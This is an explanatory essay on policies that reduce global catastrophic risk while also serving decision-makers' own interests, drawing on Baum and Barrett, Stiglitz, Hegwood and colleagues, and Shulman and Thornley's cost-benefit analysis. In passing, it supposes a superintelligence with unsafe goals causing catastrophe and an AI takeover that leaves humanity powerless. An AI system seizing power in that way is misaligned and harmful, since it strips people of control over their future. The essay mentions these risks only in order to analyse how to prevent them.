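# Win-win measures against global catastrophic risk: policies that decision-makers adopt for their own reasons

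## Why risk reduction is fitted to what decision-makers already want

A win-win measure against global catastrophic risk is a policy that makes a worldwide catastrophe less likely and leaves the people who must adopt it better off, or at least no worse off, by their own standards. Advocates look for such measures because many of those who could reduce the risk care little about it. For example, advocates can propose that a nuclear-armed state make its missiles harder to destroy in a surprise attack, rather than ask it to disarm for the sake of future generations. Commanders would then have time to check an alarm before they fire, which lowers the chance of a war begun by mistake. A general who doesn't care about future generations might still want the change because it protects the state's own forces.

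Most countries have formally backed the request for disarmament. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) obliges any nuclear-armed state that joins to take its weapons out of operation immediately and destroy them by a deadline. The preamble mentions the health of future generations as one reason among many, and also says that a world without nuclear weapons would serve national security. When the treaty's first review conference opened on November 30, 2026, 75 states had joined and 26 more had signed, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The delegates closed by rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with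 Joint Declaration* (2026). Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, and the nine states rely on it, so they do not see the security the treaty offers as a benefit. That is why the definition above uses the standards of the decision-maker, meaning any person or body whose choice settles whether a measure goes ahead, such as a legislator, a ministry, a military, a company or a voter.

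### Who accepts the far future argument

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that severely harms human civilization worldwide, up to and including extinction. Common examples are nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars disagree about how much harm counts as severe. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite thresholds that range from ten thousand deaths to the deaths of a quarter of humanity. They consider all such thresholds arbitrary and think it matters more whether an event changes the long-run course of civilization.

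That view leads to the far future argument that people should prevent catastrophes for the sake of the very many people who could live later. Baum and Barrett calculate the value of an action by multiplying the value of each possible consequence by its probability and adding up the results. The value of a consequence is the welfare in it, at every place and time, multiplied by a discount factor *D* between 0 and 1. They set *D* at 1, so that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so a catastrophe that ended civilization this century would eliminate all the welfare of that billion years, and more if humanity would otherwise have spread into space.

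Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, calls the argument sound and asks how much practical risk reduction depends on it. The worry is that most people's *D* is far from 1. Baum's most relevant figures come from *The discounting of lives saved in future generations* (Johannesson and Johansson, 1996). In that study, 850 people in Sweden chose between saving lives in their own generation and saving lives in later ones. The estimated discount rate was 25% a year in the group asked about lives 20 years ahead, 12% in the group asked about 50 years and 8% in the group asked about 100 years.

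At an annual rate *r*, one life today counts as much as (1 + *r*)^*t* lives saved *t* years from now. These rates therefore equate one present life with about 87 lives in 20 years (1.25^20), 290 in 50 years, and 2,200 in 100 years (1.08^100). The annual rate falls with distance, but the number of future lives keeps rising. It rises most steeply in the first 20 years and then by only about 4% a year until year 100, as if respondents marked a life down heavily for belonging to another generation and mildly for each further year. If the 4% growth continued for a thousand years, one present life would count as much as more than a billion billion future ones. The Swedish respondents were not asked about a thousand years, but the arithmetic supports Baum's reading that the rates imply negligible concern for the far future.

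The rates themselves are less certain. Johannesson and Johansson (1997), in *Saving Lives in the Present versus Saving Lives in the Future*, telephoned about 1,700 people and asked some to weigh 100 lives today against a number of future lives, and others to weigh 100 future lives against a number of lives today. The wording had a major effect on the trade-off. *Discounting Human Lives*, published in Resources, describes another survey, which offered a choice between saving 100 lives today and 7,000 lives in 100 years, or 70 future lives for each present one. If the Swedish ratio of 2,200 to one held generally, a clear majority should have chosen the 100 lives today, but only 47% did. About a third of the respondents explained their choices by saying that technological progress would make lives easier to save later, which is a prediction and doesn't show indifference to future lives.

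Some surveys suggest that people do care about future generations. *Society actually does want policies that benefit future generations*, in The Conversation, describes a study that offered people one policy favoring their own generation and two favoring later ones. Only a minority chose the policy favoring their own generation, and the most popular option gave benefits that grew from their own generation to their grandchildren's. Good Good Good's *New study* describes two online surveys, with 1,000 American adults in all, who cared substantially about future generations and underestimated how much other Americans did. The respondents did not have to give anything up, and grandchildren are a long way from the people of the next million years. Still, the surveys make it hard to claim that the public simply does not care. Baum admits that none of the studies cited in the 2015 paper directly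 tests how many people accept the far future argument. The safest reading is that many people's concern extends a few decades or generations ahead, much less far than the argument requires.

People in power do occasionally worry about the distant future. Baum and Barrett cite a report that President Kennedy, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, told a friend that such decisions would be easy if not for the people not yet born. They doubt that the decision would have been easy even without that concern, because people already alive were also in serious danger.

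Officials also neglect catastrophic risk for reasons that have little to do with ethics. In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams (2021, *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*) interviewed 16 people with roles in the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some worked for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, others for companies and civil society groups. A senior epidemiologist said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding from year to year. An international civil servant argued that the World Bank and the World Health Organization have little incentive to look at risk, because their staff respond to the news cycle, mandates from member states and rival agencies seeking bigger budgets. Another interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" and put more of the blame on their lack of time.

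One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to the terms they already use. Another said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury wants to know the return on the investment, and the ministry has no standard definition to offer.

One interviewee described a member of Congress who neither cared about these issues nor understood them. A senior staffer did, having been persuaded by the argument for taking some of the risks seriously. Convincing that one person in the office was enough, because the staffer, with the interviewee's help, changed a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to relevant ethics research.

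Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, and they do not offer the results as a general picture of policymaking, but their diagnosis is still useful. Some neglect of catastrophic risk is close to accidental. Busy institutions overlook the subject, and better wording or a well-placed official can bring it to their attention. Other neglect comes from economic and military competition or from the electoral calendar, and they expect better wording to do much less about it. If a government believes that a measure will weaken it against a rival, somebody has to change what the measure does for that government, because renaming it will not help.

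### Direct, indirect and very indirect approaches

Baum and Barrett distinguish three approaches to reducing risk in practice, which differ in how much the decision-maker has to care about catastrophe.

In the direct approach, researchers present their risk analysis to decision-makers, who take it into account and act. Baum and Barrett give the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who said that research on nuclear winter influenced him to act to reduce nuclear risk. Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a nuclear war as smoke from burning cities rises into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight. It could ruin harvests around the world, including in countries that took no part in the war. The astronomer Carl Sagan, then at the height of his popularity, did much to publicize the research.

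The case rests on Gorbachev's own recollection, and it is weaker evidence for the far future argument than it may seem. Sagan stressed what extinction would mean for the long term, but nuclear winter would also have starved Soviet citizens within a few years of a war, so even a leader with no interest in the distant future had good reason to fear it. Presenting a risk directly doesn't require appealing to the far future, and the direct approach is most likely to work when the danger is near and threatens the listener too.

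Analysis of catastrophic risk often fails to persuade decision-makers. Baum and Barrett give differences in ethics as one reason: people may discount future consequences, follow rules or ideals of character instead of adding up consequences, or have no formal ethics at all. Some people also do not want to hear the analysis for political, cultural or economic reasons, and more research will not persuade them. Baum and Barrett cite the rejection of climate science and of expert advice on vaccines as examples.

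The indirect approach is mainstreaming, which means building a low-priority concern into an activity that already has high priority. Specialists in natural hazards developed it for communities that were exposed to disaster but cared more about economic development. A town that would never draw up a separate plan for hurricane flooding may well deal with it through ordinary urban planning. Baum and Barrett suggest that the Ukraine crisis of 2014 gave an opening to discuss the risk of nuclear war. They also suggest that worry about unemployment from automation gives an opening to discuss artificial superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans), which in 2018 they could still call a fringe topic in policy circles. Both examples are opportunities for discussion, and neither includes a measure that somebody then adopted, so they are weak evidence that mainstreaming works on catastrophic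 risk as it has on floods.

Baum and Barrett's "very indirect approach" relies on co-benefits, which are benefits of a risk-reducing measure that have nothing to do with the catastrophic risk. Someone who cycles to work for the exercise also saves energy, whatever they think about climate change. Advocates need not mention the risk, so the approach can work on people who are completely indifferent to it. Baum and Barrett extend the idea to elections, suggesting that when one party has the stronger climate policy but voters rank climate low, campaigners can support that party on the issues voters do care about.

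Relying on co-benefits takes a lot of work, because an advocate has to know what a particular ministry or company wants, can do and will refuse. Baum and Barrett therefore treat listening to decision-makers as part of the research.

### How much risk the approach can reach

Baum thinks it obvious that more gets done when risk reduction fits what people already care about, but finds that this point is largely missing from earlier research. Baum names Richard Posner as the main forerunner. Posner argued in 2004 that some measures against human extinction are worth their cost even to someone who values only the present generation and the next. Baum's 2015 paper extends this argument to people who care only about their own communities, or only about themselves. Another 2015 paper by Baum, on "winter-safe deterrence", discusses nuclear winter in terms meant to appeal to the nuclear-armed states.

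The same thinking shaped the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the think tank that Baum and Barrett founded in 2011. *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (Baum 2015) described GCRI's main project as analyzing the risks, evaluating the actions that might reduce them, and then comparing those actions with what people are already doing. Alongside the research, staff would ask people in government, industry and elsewhere what actions they could reasonably take. Baum calls the comparison with existing efforts additionality, meaning the part of a measure's effect that would not have happened without the effort to promote it. This test is especially awkward for win-win measures, because the better a measure suits a decision-maker, the more likely it is to happen anyway, in which case its promoters have added nothing. GCRI's *Solutions & Strategy* acknowledges that important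 decision-makers often do not share the institute's beliefs and values, and commits the institute to solutions that "work from their perspective, not ours".

Baum claims that people can reduce a large portion of total global catastrophic risk, "probably a large majority", without any appeal to the far future. Baum supports this with a survey of eight categories of risk, from environmental change and pandemics to physics experiments and risks that nobody has yet identified, considering for each when the catastrophe could happen and what else people would gain by preventing it. Very few of the known risks belong only to the far future (the gradual warming of the Sun is one), so nearly all prevention has some value for people alive now or soon. In most categories, prevention also has other benefits. Better public health systems, for instance, help against outbreaks of every size, even if a civilization-ending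 pandemic never comes.

Baum bases the "large majority" on a survey of examples, and does not estimate how large each risk is or how much of it the attractive measures would remove. The claim that people "can reduce" most of the total risk would be true even if cheap and popular measures removed only a small part of the risk in every category. Baum also concedes that a near date does not guarantee a motive, since people often care little even about catastrophes several decades away.

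The examples also vary in quality. For energy efficiency, Baum cites a McKinsey study that found net savings for those who cut their emissions. For AI, the suggested co-benefit is that a system designed to be safe could also help with other social problems, if someone can build one with enough confidence. Some measures, such as giving up a promising technology altogether, require sacrifices that Baum thinks only the far future might justify. It is unknown how much of the total risk depends on such measures, and Baum lists this as a question for future quantitative research.

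## How to compare measures by their chance of being adopted

A useful comparison of measures combines how much each would reduce risk with what it takes to get it adopted. An analyst who ranks measures only by risk reduction can end up recommending something that nobody will carry out. For example, economists have spent decades calculating the best tax on carbon emissions, but as Baum pointed out in 2015, the actual tax in most of the world was zero during that time. Ranking measures only by popularity is also a mistake, because a popular measure may need no help.

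### Counting reluctance as a cost

Baum and Barrett start from cost-effectiveness, adapting a formula that Barrett had published separately:

cost-effectiveness = *R* × *X* / *C*

Here *R* is how much the action reduces the probability of global catastrophe, *X* is the severity of the catastrophe and *C* is the cost of the action. Severity is hard to work with because a loss that lasts into the far future could be astronomically large or infinite. But the same *X* appears in every action's score, so it cancels when an analyst compares two actions, and only *R* / *C* matters. However, using a single *X* treats a catastrophe from which civilization recovers as equal in severity to one that ends it, and Baum and Barrett mention a dispute over whether an infinite *X* cancels at all.

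The formula also separates the size of a risk from the opportunity to reduce it, so a smaller risk with a cheap remedy can score higher than a huge one that nobody can do much about.

Choosing a set of actions with a fixed budget is what mathematicians call a knapsack problem, after a traveler who wants to fit the most valuable set of items into a bag. The best set may leave out the action with the most benefit per dollar. Suppose that a foundation has $10 million. A large action costs $6 million and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 9 in a million. Two small actions cost $5 million each, and each lowers the probability by 7 in a million. The large action has the most benefit per dollar, but funding it leaves $4 million, which is too little for either small action. Funding both small actions uses the whole budget and lowers the probability by 14 in a million.

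Baum and Barrett account for reluctance in this framework by asking the people who would have to act. If an institution's rules or culture make an action impossible, the analyst drops it. If the institution could act but would rather not, the analyst includes in *C* the money and staff time needed to motivate it. Suppose winning over the officials responsible adds $1 million to the cost of each of the two small actions. Every action then costs $6 million, so the foundation can afford only one. Its best choice becomes the large action, with 9 units, even though no estimate of risk has changed.

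Treating reluctance as a cost makes sense when enough effort will usually persuade the decision-maker. It makes less sense when the outcome is uncertain, because a campaign costs the same whether it wins or loses. It also fails when the decision-maker stands to lose by acting and no affordable campaign will change that. An advocate therefore needs to know whether the decision-maker has a reason to agree, and how much a campaign would change the chance of adoption.

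### The adoption condition

A decision-maker has a reason to adopt a measure when

*g* + *w* × *R* × *X* ≥ *c*

The decision-maker's own gain from co-benefits is *g*, and their own cost is *c*. Both include whatever the decision-maker counts, such as votes, prestige or military security. *R* × *X* is the loss to everyone that the measure prevents on average, and *w* is the share of that loss the decision-maker cares about.

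Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, and that a government can lower its probability by one in a million with a safety measure that costs $50 million. On average, the measure saves the world $100 million, twice what it costs. If the government counts only the 1% of the damage that would fall on its own citizens, it values that saving at $1 million. It then has a reason to adopt the measure only if the measure brings at least $49 million in other gains.

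Baum and Barrett's three approaches can each change a different part of the condition. Presenting the risk directly can raise *w*, or the decision-maker's estimate of *R*. Mainstreaming can lower *c*, because an existing procedure already has staff and a budget. Looking for co-benefits means looking for measures with a high *g*. For a decision-maker wholly indifferent to catastrophe, *w* is zero, so *g* alone has to cover *c*.

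Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee adoption. Overworked lawmakers, like those described to Nathan and Hyams, could overlook a measure that would serve them well. The condition also has to hold separately for every body that can block the measure, so a large gain for a health ministry doesn't help if the treasury has to pay for the measure and gets nothing in return.

### What promotion adds

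An advocate's own contribution depends on the difference that promotion makes:

value of promotion = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) × *s* × *R*

*A*₁ is the chance of adoption with promotion and *A*₀ is the chance without it, so the bracket measures additionality, or how much promotion raises the chance of adoption. *R* is now the risk reduction if the decision-maker carries out the full design, and *s* is the share of that reduction that remains after negotiation. The table compares three hypothetical measures, with risk in the same units as before.

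| Measure | *A*₀ | *A*₁ | *s* | *R* | Expected reduction with promotion (*A*₁ × *s* × *R*) | Value of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 10 | 0.20 | (0.02 − 0.01) × 1 × 10 = 0.10 |
| Popular, likely to pass anyway | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.48 | (0.60 − 0.55) × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04 |
| Modest, rescued by promotion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | (0.50 − 0.10) × 0.8 × 1 = 0.32 |

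An advocate does the most good by promoting the modest measure, eight times as much as by promoting the popular one. The popular measure has the highest expected reduction, but most of that reduction would come without any campaign. The radical measure ranks first only on *R*, which doesn't account for the chance of adoption.

The modest measure's lead over the radical one is less secure. The two would tie if a campaign could raise the radical measure's chance from 1% to 4.2%, and few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance. If the radical measure removed 100 units instead of 10, a shift of one percentage point would be worth 1.0, more than anything else in the table. Advocates of ambitious proposals may therefore favour them because they expect a larger *R*, or a larger shift in the chance of adoption, than their critics do. The modest measure also loses its lead if promoting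 it costs more than 3.2 times as much as promoting the radical one.

The formula assumes that promotion changes a measure's chance of adoption but not its content. Often an advocate can influence the content more than the chance of adoption. Suppose the popular measure would lose half its risk-reducing effect in negotiation if nobody defended it, but only a fifth if an advocate helped with the drafting. The value of promotion is then 0.60 × 0.8 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.205, about five times the figure in the table. The congressional staffer in Nathan and Hyams's interviews influenced content in this way by changing a few words in a directive.

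The hardest number to estimate is *A*₀, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) offers a good substitute from local referendums on land conservation. It compares municipalities where a referendum barely failed with those where one barely passed, since a few votes either way are close to chance and the two groups should otherwise be alike. The places where it barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums each and passed about 0.28 more. Winning a close vote therefore added about 0.72 of a successful referendum, because some places that narrowly lost passed one later. Land conservation is a familiar local issue with organized supporters, whereas a campaign against an obscure catastrophic risk may not get a second attempt. In that case, less of its success would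 have happened anyway.

### Why a beneficial measure may still be waiting

If a measure's co-benefits alone cover its cost, the decision-maker should have adopted it already, so an advocate who finds that it has not been adopted has reason to ask what prevented it. Such measures may still be the easiest to promote, as Baum expects. He describes reducing catastrophic risk as a bonus of some actions that "might as well be taken anyway".

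While advising the US president on the Council of Economic Advisers from 1993 to 1997, the economist Joseph Stiglitz found that even Pareto improvements, which make somebody better off and nobody worse off, were hard to carry out. He asked why in *The Private Uses of Public Interests* (Stiglitz 1998). A few of the changes discussed in Washington met that definition strictly, and many others would have hurt only a small group. In a later article, Stiglitz recalled that the Council could not push such reforms through, although in a democracy they should have had overwhelming support.

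Sometimes the decision-maker doesn't know about the gain. This is the best case for an advocate, because informing them takes little effort and can make adoption much more likely. Lack of knowledge may be part of why households and companies miss chances to save money on energy.

In other cases one party pays and another gains. For example, a landlord pays to insulate an apartment, but the tenant gets the lower heating bill. Governments have the same problem when one ministry pays for prevention and another saves money as a result. More information won't help, since everyone involved may already understand the situation. The advocate has to change the measure so that whoever pays also gains.

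A third obstacle is coordination. Several AI companies might all prefer that everyone run a demanding safety test before releasing a product, but the first company to delay a release for testing loses customers to the rest. Each company therefore has its own reason to adopt the test only if the others adopt it too. Persuading them one at a time achieves little, so the advocate needs a rule or agreement that binds them all.

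The gain may also not exist, perhaps because the advocate has overlooked a drawback that officials can see from the inside, such as staff time, legal exposure or an angry group of voters. A refusal is then evidence about the measure, and the evidence is stronger the longer the officials have known about the proposal.

Suppose an advocate initially gives a proposal a 50% chance of benefiting a ministry, and the ministry would never adopt a proposal that didn't benefit it. If the proposal has gone unadopted for 20 years, and a beneficial one would have had a 90% chance of adoption by now, the chance that it is beneficial falls to about 9%. If it is new, and a beneficial one would have had only a 10% chance of adoption so far, the chance falls only to about 47%. An old win-win proposal therefore needs a specific explanation of what blocked it, and preferably of what has changed.

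### The difficulty of pleasing everyone

Many of Stiglitz's reforms would have hurt a small group, and a group that loses can often block a change. The more groups a change affects, the more likely it is that one of them loses. In *Why win-wins are rare in complex environmental management*, Hegwood, Langendorf and Burgess (2021) define a win-win as a Pareto improvement and prove that, under uncertainty, the probability that one exists strictly falls with each added objective, stakeholder or constraint.

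The work began with a disagreement between modelers and managers. Large modeling studies often find room for win-wins, such as higher profits for fisheries along with better protection for endangered species, but people who run fisheries tend to doubt them. *Quantifying the "manager's intuition" about tradeoffs* explains why the managers may be right. A fishery may be able to earn more and kill fewer endangered animals only by shrinking its fleet, which eliminates jobs. Or the plan may require scientists and inspectors that the fishery doesn't have, and a constraint like that can only reduce the number of options.

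Suppose that a proposed change has an 80% chance of leaving any one party no worse off, independently of the others. The chance that it leaves none of three parties worse off is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With five parties it is about 33%, and with ten about 11%. In practice, parties' interests are rarely independent. Parties who want the same things behave almost like a single party, so the chance falls more slowly as they are added. It falls much faster with rivals who each count the other's gain as a loss.

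These figures describe a single fixed design, but an advocate whose first version fails can try another. If there were 20 designs with independent chances, the probability that at least one suited all ten parties would be about 90%. With twenty parties, it would be about 21%. Redesign can therefore make many measures acceptable, though extra parties make this harder. In practice the gain would be smaller, since variants of one proposal tend to upset the same people.

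Hegwood and her colleagues also examined how steep trade-offs are. A trade-off curve shows the most of one objective that a manager can get at each level of another. It is concave if it bulges outward, so that the manager can get a good deal of both objectives, and convex if it bends inward. The team analyzed 280 earlier trade-off models, according to *Win-wins in environmental management hard to find* (2022), an account from their research institute, CIRES, at the University of Colorado Boulder. Of the curves for two objectives, 77% were concave.

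Hegwood and colleagues warn that this apparent good news for win-wins can mislead, because a study that is right about two objectives can still understate the trade-offs in a decision that involves ten. They measure the severity of a trade-off by the largest share of every objective's maximum that a manager can reach at the same time, and prove that this share shrinks as objectives are added. With two objectives, a manager can reach 71% of both maximums on a concave curve shaped like a quarter circle, against 50% on a straight line. Surfaces of the same two kinds allow 32% and 10% with ten objectives, and 10% and 1% with a hundred. Both shares keep falling toward zero as the number of objectives grows.

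The proof assumes a fixed set of options. New technology or a change in the rules can add options by removing barriers, which Hegwood told CIRES makes win-wins more attainable. Payments can also turn a loser into a winner. *The Private Provision of International Impure Public Goods* (Altemeyer-Bartscher, Markandya and Rübbelke, 2011) proposes a scheme of climate taxes and international transfers that works this way. Some worthwhile measures fall just short of a win-win. An Australian shrimp fishery lost a little of its catch but caught far fewer turtles after it fitted its nets with devices that let turtles escape.

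The proof also concerns improvements for everyone whose interests count, but adopting a measure requires only the agreement of those who can stop it. A safety procedure inside one ministry may need two or three signatures, while a treaty may need approval from dozens of governments and their legislatures. The result is therefore a much more serious problem for treaties than for measures that a single body can carry out alone.

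### Public goods that also bring private benefits

Lower catastrophic risk is a public good, because everyone benefits from it, including those who contributed nothing. Economists usually predict that each party will contribute too little to such a good and that the shortfall will grow with the size of the group. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, studied public goods that also give the buyer a private benefit. In their model, a buyer keeps buying until the price of one more unit equals the value that buyer places on its private and public benefits combined. The buyer does not count the benefit to everyone else. This is the adoption condition applied one unit at a time, with the private benefit as *g*.

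A party can enjoy the public benefit when others provide it, but it gets the private benefit only by contributing. Cornes and Sandler compare the private benefit's effect to that of a property right, and show that with private benefits the shortfall in contributions need not grow with the group. The effect is strongest when the two benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A party may then contribute more when others do.

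Cornes and Sandler's main example is NATO. Nuclear deterrence protected all the allies at once, so in the 1960s an ally could spend less on defense as the others spent more. Conventional forces mainly protect the area where they are stationed. Under the doctrine of flexible response, which Cornes and Sandler date to 1973, NATO planned for a war in Europe to begin with conventional fighting, so European allies needed conventional forces of their own alongside the nuclear ones. The model predicted that when others spent more, an ally would now cut its own spending by less than before, or even raise it. A test on nine allies strongly supported this prediction. The case is good evidence that private benefits can keep allies contributing, though it doesn't show that the extra weapons made a catastrophe less likely.

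*Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy* (Finus and Rübbelke 2008) is less encouraging about treaties. In its simplest model, identical countries each decide whether to cut emissions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten countries, a cut costs a country $100, and each cut gives every country a climate benefit worth $30. A country that cuts alone pays $100 and gets $30 in benefits, although the world gets $300. If four countries sign a treaty to cut, each gets $120 in benefits and comes out $20 ahead. The treaty is stable because, if one member left, the other three would each be paying $100 for $90 in benefits, so they would stop cutting and the country that left would get nothing.

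In this model, a moderate private benefit can be worse than none. If each country that cuts emissions also gains a private health benefit of $25, three members are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, since each receives $90 plus $25. A fourth member would come out $45 ahead by staying but $90 ahead by leaving, because it would still benefit from the other three countries' cuts without paying for its own. It therefore leaves, and the number of countries cutting emissions falls from four to three. Once the private benefit exceeds $70, every country gains by cutting alone, so all ten do.

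That reversal depends on countries facing an all-or-nothing choice. In a second model, countries choose how much to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. Private benefits then lead every country to cut more, whether or not it joins the treaty, but the treaty stays at three members. In a third model, the climate benefits also taper off as total cuts grow, and no treaty of more than two members is stable when three or more countries are involved. Private benefits make a two-member treaty possible in slightly more circumstances, but this advantage almost disappears with ten countries.

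Both pairs of economists find that private benefits can get parties to act. Finus and Rübbelke add that these benefits do little to keep countries in a treaty, since a country that leaves can still enjoy them. Their model treats all countries as identical, and they suggest that later models allow for the larger private benefits they expect in developing countries. As it stands, their work favors measures that benefit a country even if it acts alone over measures that need many countries to sign on together.

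### Six conditions for a worthwhile win-win measure

The adoption condition tests whether a decision-maker has a reason to act. Whether the measure is also worth promoting depends on the decision-maker's other options, what would have happened anyway, and the measure's final effect on risk. A good candidate meets six conditions, most of which can be met to varying degrees.

1. **The decision-maker gains.** The gains have to cover the costs as the decision-maker counts them, and the same goes for every other body that can block the measure.

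2. **No cheaper measure gives the same gain without the risk reduction.** A government that wants clean air can burn less coal, which also protects the climate. It can also, as Finus and Rübbelke note, install equipment that removes sulfur from the smoke, which does nothing for the climate. If the equipment is cheaper, a government that cares only about air quality will choose it.

3. **The measure would not happen anyway.** An advocate should be able to name the obstacle that promotion removes. If there is none, the effort is better spent on the content of the measure, or on a different one.

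4. **The risk-reducing part survives bargaining.** When a measure's supporters want it for the co-benefits, they can trade away the part that lowers catastrophic risk and still get what they came for. The safest designs produce the co-benefit and the risk reduction by the same means, so that nobody can remove one and keep the other.

5. **The interest lasts.** Fuel prices, governments and rivalries change, and a measure that needs yearly funding can lose its support along with the reason for it. A one-time change is less exposed. An insulated building stays insulated when fuel becomes cheap.

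6. **No other catastrophic risk rises.** Baum and Barrett's main example is artificial superintelligence. A superintelligence with unsafe goals could itself cause a catastrophe, but one with safe goals could help prevent others, so a decision not to launch it carries risks too. Weighing the two requires estimates of both, and the estimates for superintelligence are among the least certain. Spare capacity in supply chains is an easier case, because it would help society through many different catastrophes and has no obvious tendency to cause one.

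## Using tests and procedures that governments already have

Governments already have standard tests and procedures for deciding which dangers deserve money and attention. If a measure against global catastrophe passes one of these tests or fits into an existing procedure, its advocates don't have to create a new institution or persuade anyone to care about the far future. Officials can approve it for the same reasons they approve a safer road or a flood barrier.

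### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required US agencies to do cost-benefit analyses of major regulations, which means comparing a policy's costs and benefits in monetary terms. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to catastrophic risk. They conclude that the United States should spend much more on prevention, even if the analysis gives no weight to future generations.

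Their argument starts from the danger to people alive now. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take most of their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential) from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant.

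The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so if such a catastrophe happens, an average American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The estimate assumes that every existential catastrophe kills billions, though Ord's 10% would also include an AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless.

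Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

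Shulman and Thornley then estimate the cost of a ten-year prevention program. It includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, a national network for detecting new pathogens, taking land-based nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety and governance. The itemized costs total about $320 billion, and they use $400 billion to be safe. They expect the program to lower the probability of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This figure is a judgment that they say they don't have the space to defend fully.

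On cautious assumptions, the benefit to Americans is:

- 0.001 × 5/9 ≈ 0.00055, the reduction in each American's risk of death
- 0.00055 × 330 million people = 181,500 lives saved on average
- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit by 7% a year, the highest standard federal rate, as if it all arrived at the end of the decade. The program returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and their share alone, worth $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

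### If the risk is ten times lower

Ord's estimates could easily be far too high. Suppose the true risk is 0.185% per decade, a tenth of the original figure, and the program still removes the same share of it. The table shows the result under the cautious assumptions above and under those Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable: a larger reduction in risk, an $11.8 million value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate.

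| Risk over the decade | Reduction (percentage points) | Assumptions | Benefit | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | 0.1 | Cautious | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 1.85% | 0.5 | Preferred | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
| 0.185% | 0.01 | Cautious | $65 billion | $0.16 |
| 0.185% | 0.05 | Preferred | $805 billion | $2 |

At the lower risk, the program fails on cautious assumptions but passes on the preferred ones. Its rank among other projects also changes. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 2016 review by Mechler that found a median return of about $4 per dollar across measures against ordinary disasters. A ministry with a limited budget would rank a program that returns $20 per dollar above those measures and one that returns $2 below them.

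The case for the pandemic measures is stronger than it appears from the table. They account for about $300 billion of the itemized costs, or $30 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley show that they can pay for themselves even without counting the benefits of preventing unprecedented disasters. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. The world has had about one pandemic that bad per century, so the annual chance is roughly 1%, and the measures would need to lower it by a fifth. Shulman and Thornley think this "seems easily achievable". One event per century is weak evidence of how often such pandemics occur, but it is better than the evidence for how often to expect a catastrophe that kills billions.

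The nuclear and AI measures cost only about $20 billion in total. On the cautious assumptions, they would be worth that much if they lowered the probability of catastrophe by 3 in 100,000 over the decade. Even if the risk is ten times lower than Ord thinks, this reduction is only about 2% of the combined nuclear and AI risk. It is harder to know whether the measures would help at all, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures.

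### Would concern for the far future achieve much more?

Shulman and Thornley compare two policies. One funds every measure that passes a cost-benefit test. The other treats the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad and accepts extreme sacrifices to prevent it. Under the second policy, a government might pay researchers high salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies, or build self-sustaining underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject that policy, and that the cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

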